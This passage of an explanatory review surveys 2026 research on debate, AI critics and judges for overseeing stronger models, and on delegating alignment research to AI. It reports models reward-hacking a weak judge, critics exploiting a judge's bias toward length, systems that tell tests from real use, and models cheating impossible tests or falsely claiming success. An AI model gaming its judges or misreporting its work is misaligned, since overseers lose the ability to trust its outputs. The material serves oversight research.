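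The gain on related questions could easily be chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over, since people did about as well on the related question as on the one debated. But the interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse on the related question to 15 points better, which does not rule out a large drop.

Combining judges looked more promising. After people had answered, the researchers put those who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and gave more weight to confident votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy among 127 people, who were right 63% of the time before discussing the question and 62% afterwards.

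### AI judges

People are too slow to judge the millions of answers that training requires, so developers would like a weaker AI model to judge them. Carro and colleagues had several models judge the same debates, about 200 each.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
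| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | no |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

Most of these models could already answer the questions correctly, so debate could add little. That can't explain why Gemma, a very small model, fell from 72% accuracy to chance. Well-written false arguments apparently swayed it about as much as true ones.

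To create more room for improvement, the researchers also instructed judge models to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate helped some of these judges, especially Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse after the debate than before it. The researchers had told the judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if they met strong reasons, so a judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

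Panels of AI judges brought little improvement. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, judges that disagreed with the majority tended to switch to its view, and they did so more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong. Seven judges did no better than three. Discussion helped only in panels of seven that mixed different models, which is consistent with copies sharing blind spots.

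### One critic is enough, if the judge checks it

Two other studies looked at debate as a training tool. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weak judge produce better training labels, meaning verdicts on which answers deserve a reward. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. In the debate version, a second copy of the model acted as critic and said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Neither copy of the strong model had to defend a view it thought was false, which makes the comparison fairer than one where a consultant is told to lie.

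The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles, all with solutions that a computer can check. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. It also shows the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Solver and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
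|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 7.3 to 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | none | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | none | 67% | 53% |

In the top three rows, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. For example, a critic might name an input on which the program fails, and the judge could work through it. In the bottom two rows, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised both sides' arguments and stopped checking. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were missing in the same two pairings, these five pairings can't show which matters more.

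Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions, reducing the share they accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no difference. A client can easily copy this by asking a second chatbot what is wrong with the first one's answer, then looking up the problems it raises. If she only compares how persuasive the two sound, she is doing what the judges in the bottom rows did.

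Elasky and colleagues tested the labels but didn't train anything on them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on difficult maths problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker Gemini model judged its answer correct. They had an answer key but used it only for measurement.

Without a critic, the judge approved more and more answers while the share of correct ones fell. The model had learned to write wrong answers that the judge would approve, a failure known as *reward hacking*. When the same model also played a critic, whose reward rose as the judge's approval of the answer fell, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. At its best, the model trained with a critic solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the answer key. The two-point gain is small, but the sustained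 accuracy is more useful, because a developer who trains a model to write legal opinions sees only the rising approval and has no answer key to show when to stop.

The critic can fool the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a complicated error. They think that training with debate will produce critics that exploit the judge unless somebody restrains them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the critic misled the judge with spurious objections even as the answers improved.

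### When questioning one model can justify belief

Most people consult one chatbot and ask it follow-up questions, which is closer to consultancy than to debate. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out conditions under which such questioning gives the user good reason to accept a claim. They adapted the idea of interactive proofs to allow for a human checker who makes mistakes.

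In one procedure, the client accepts a claim only after it has passed a set number of checks, and rejects it as soon as it fails one. A check counts only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the model answers. Asking the model for a simpler explanation may help the client choose the next check, but the answer is not evidence for the claim.

Suppose that each check lets a false claim through with probability at most $s$, and that the client makes a mistake in at most a share $e$ of checks. If the model always supplies what she asks for, then after $k$ checks

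$$P(\text{accept a false claim})\le(s+e)^k,\qquad P(\text{accept a true claim})\ge(1-e)^k$$

With $s=0.5$ and $e=0.02$, the guarantees are as follows.

| Checks | A false claim passes at most | A true claim passes at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.14% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 67% |

More checks protect the client from false claims, but they also give her more chances to reject a true one. If she gets tired and her error rate rises, the last column gets worse quickly.

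The value of $s$ matters even more. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who checks a conference schedule for conflicts by picking a requirement at random, such as a speaker who can't attend on Friday, and comparing it with the schedule. If the schedule breaks only one of 20 requirements, a random check finds the conflict one time in 20. After checking 10 different requirements, she still has an even chance of having missed it, so she might as well check all 20. Random checks save work only when a false claim would fail many of them, as a wrong matrix product does.

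For legal or dental advice, nobody knows how likely a question is to expose an error, so the theorem doesn't apply. Small checks can also mislead when combined. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but they disagreed so much about individual steps that the combined verdict was unreliable. The new paper's own simulations had mixed results, and they used a second language model as the checker, so they don't show how well people would do.

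### Automated judges that copy experts

A developer can also try to record how experts judge and build a machine that judges the way they do. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) did this for AI answers about the news. Most of them work at Forum AI, a company that builds such judges.

A team first interviewed senior experts about particular AI answers, asking what they noticed and why it mattered, and used the interviews to write a set of standards. Other experts, such as journalists who had covered one subject for decades, used the standards to label a collection of answers. The team then adjusted an AI judge until it agreed with these labels about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

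On answers held back for testing, two experts' agreement was 0.69 to 0.83 on the quality of an answer's sources and 0.72 on its neutrality, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.81 to 0.97 on sources and 0.86 on neutrality. The judge's scores use a different scale, on which 1 is also perfect, so they don't mean that it beat the experts. AI models without the standards did much worse on sources.

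The judge reproduces an expert consensus, so if experts share a mistake, as doctors did about the heart drugs, the judge learns it and repeats it thousands of times a day. When experts disagreed, a senior colleague decided or a larger group voted. That gives the judge a single label to learn, but a client who reads "neutral" can't tell that two of five experts might have chosen a different label.

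Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies can't credibly grade their own work. The same applies to a company that sells judges and reports how well they perform. It sensibly keeps its test questions secret so that AI developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the questions.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein found that expert intuition is reliable when the environment is regular enough to learn from and experts get feedback on their judgements. Experts in some fields get hardly any feedback.

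### Can people delegate research that experts judge differently?

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is such a field. A popular plan is to have AI systems do more and more of it. Each generation would help researchers decide whether the next is safe to use, and the next would then take over part of the work.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, argue that this plan could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the AI systems doing the research is trying to deceive them. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as success, from "fuzzy" tasks, where they don't. It isn't safe to test whether a powerful system will do harm by giving it the opportunity, so researchers have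 to study substitutes, such as its behaviour in staged tests or weaker models with faults they have planted, and then judge what the results imply about the real system. That judgement is a fuzzy task, and people may get it wrong in a consistent way.

Somebody also has to combine the test results into an overall estimate of the danger. That estimate could be badly wrong even if each test report is accurate, because tests, like reviewers, can all miss the same problem. If every test relies on the system being unable to tell a test from real use, and it can, they may all miss the danger.

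Human researchers face these problems too, as Bowkis and colleagues accept. They give five reasons why errors in AI research should be harder to find:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- AI systems make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. A system might, for instance, give a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model under test.
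- Copies of one model share its errors.
- There will be far more research to read.
- Some arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow.

The first reason is the strongest because it describes what happened to the maths model trained without a critic. The others are plausible, but an experiment measuring how often reviewers miss errors in comparable human and AI research would make the argument more convincing. The available figures show that errors are common, but not that they are hard to spot. When developers set impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases.

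In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible "aether", until experiments showed they were wrong. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers may not get that chance, since they might discover a mistake only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

Wentworth had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by thinking about the client. He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. She doesn't know enough to see that her request makes no sense. In his more serious example, an employee asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. Other software shows that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, so the boss trusts the answer. But the model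 has only produced the kind of text that usually follows such a question. The example is dated because developers have since trained models to answer questions more directly, and Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler.

Trial and error can't help a client who doesn't notice when something has gone wrong. A better user interface could prevent some mistakes, but only ones its designer knows about. Wentworth therefore advises people who hope to delegate alignment research to learn as much of it as they can first, especially the difficult parts. He thinks even partial understanding helps.

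In the comments under Wentworth's essay, Steven Byrnes points out that if people can't recognise a correct solution, they can't find one by themselves either, so the argument gives no reason to prefer human research. Wentworth answers that people who want to delegate the problem have usually not tried to understand it. Holden Karnofsky says this doesn't describe him. He wants people to do alignment research now, partly so that they can direct AI systems later, and he notes that non-experts work productively with experts all the time. Vanessa Kosoy thinks careful people could benefit from delegating, because it is easier to understand an idea than to invent it. She worries more about a reckless company that asks its AI system for a plan and carries it out. By the end, the participants agree that knowledge helps the client and disagree mainly about how much she needs.

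The evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic's automated researchers (August 2026), which worked on alignment problems where success could be measured. The debate experiment on maths can also be scored. Training with a weak judge gives worse results than training with correct answers, and the answer key shows how much of that gap a method closes. The critic closed about 45% of it. An AI system could try hundreds of methods and report a score for each, and a person who couldn't have invented the best one could still confirm its score on new problems.

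This is consistent with Bowkis and colleagues, who expect AI systems to do well on crisp tasks, and it shows that delegation can begin before anyone has solved the fuzzy ones. How much can be delegated depends on how much of the field researchers can turn into problems with a score. Someone still has to judge whether a method that works on maths, where an answer key exists, would also work on questions without one.

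In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Dalcy suggests that past breakthroughs could provide some of the missing answer keys. Researchers could train an AI system only on texts written before Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948, give it the problems that engineers faced at the time, and see whether it arrives at something like his theory. A judge who has studied the theory could recognise it even if she could not have invented it. Dalcy admits that there may be too few well-documented breakthroughs for this, and that a system which rediscovers an old theory could still fail on a new problem.
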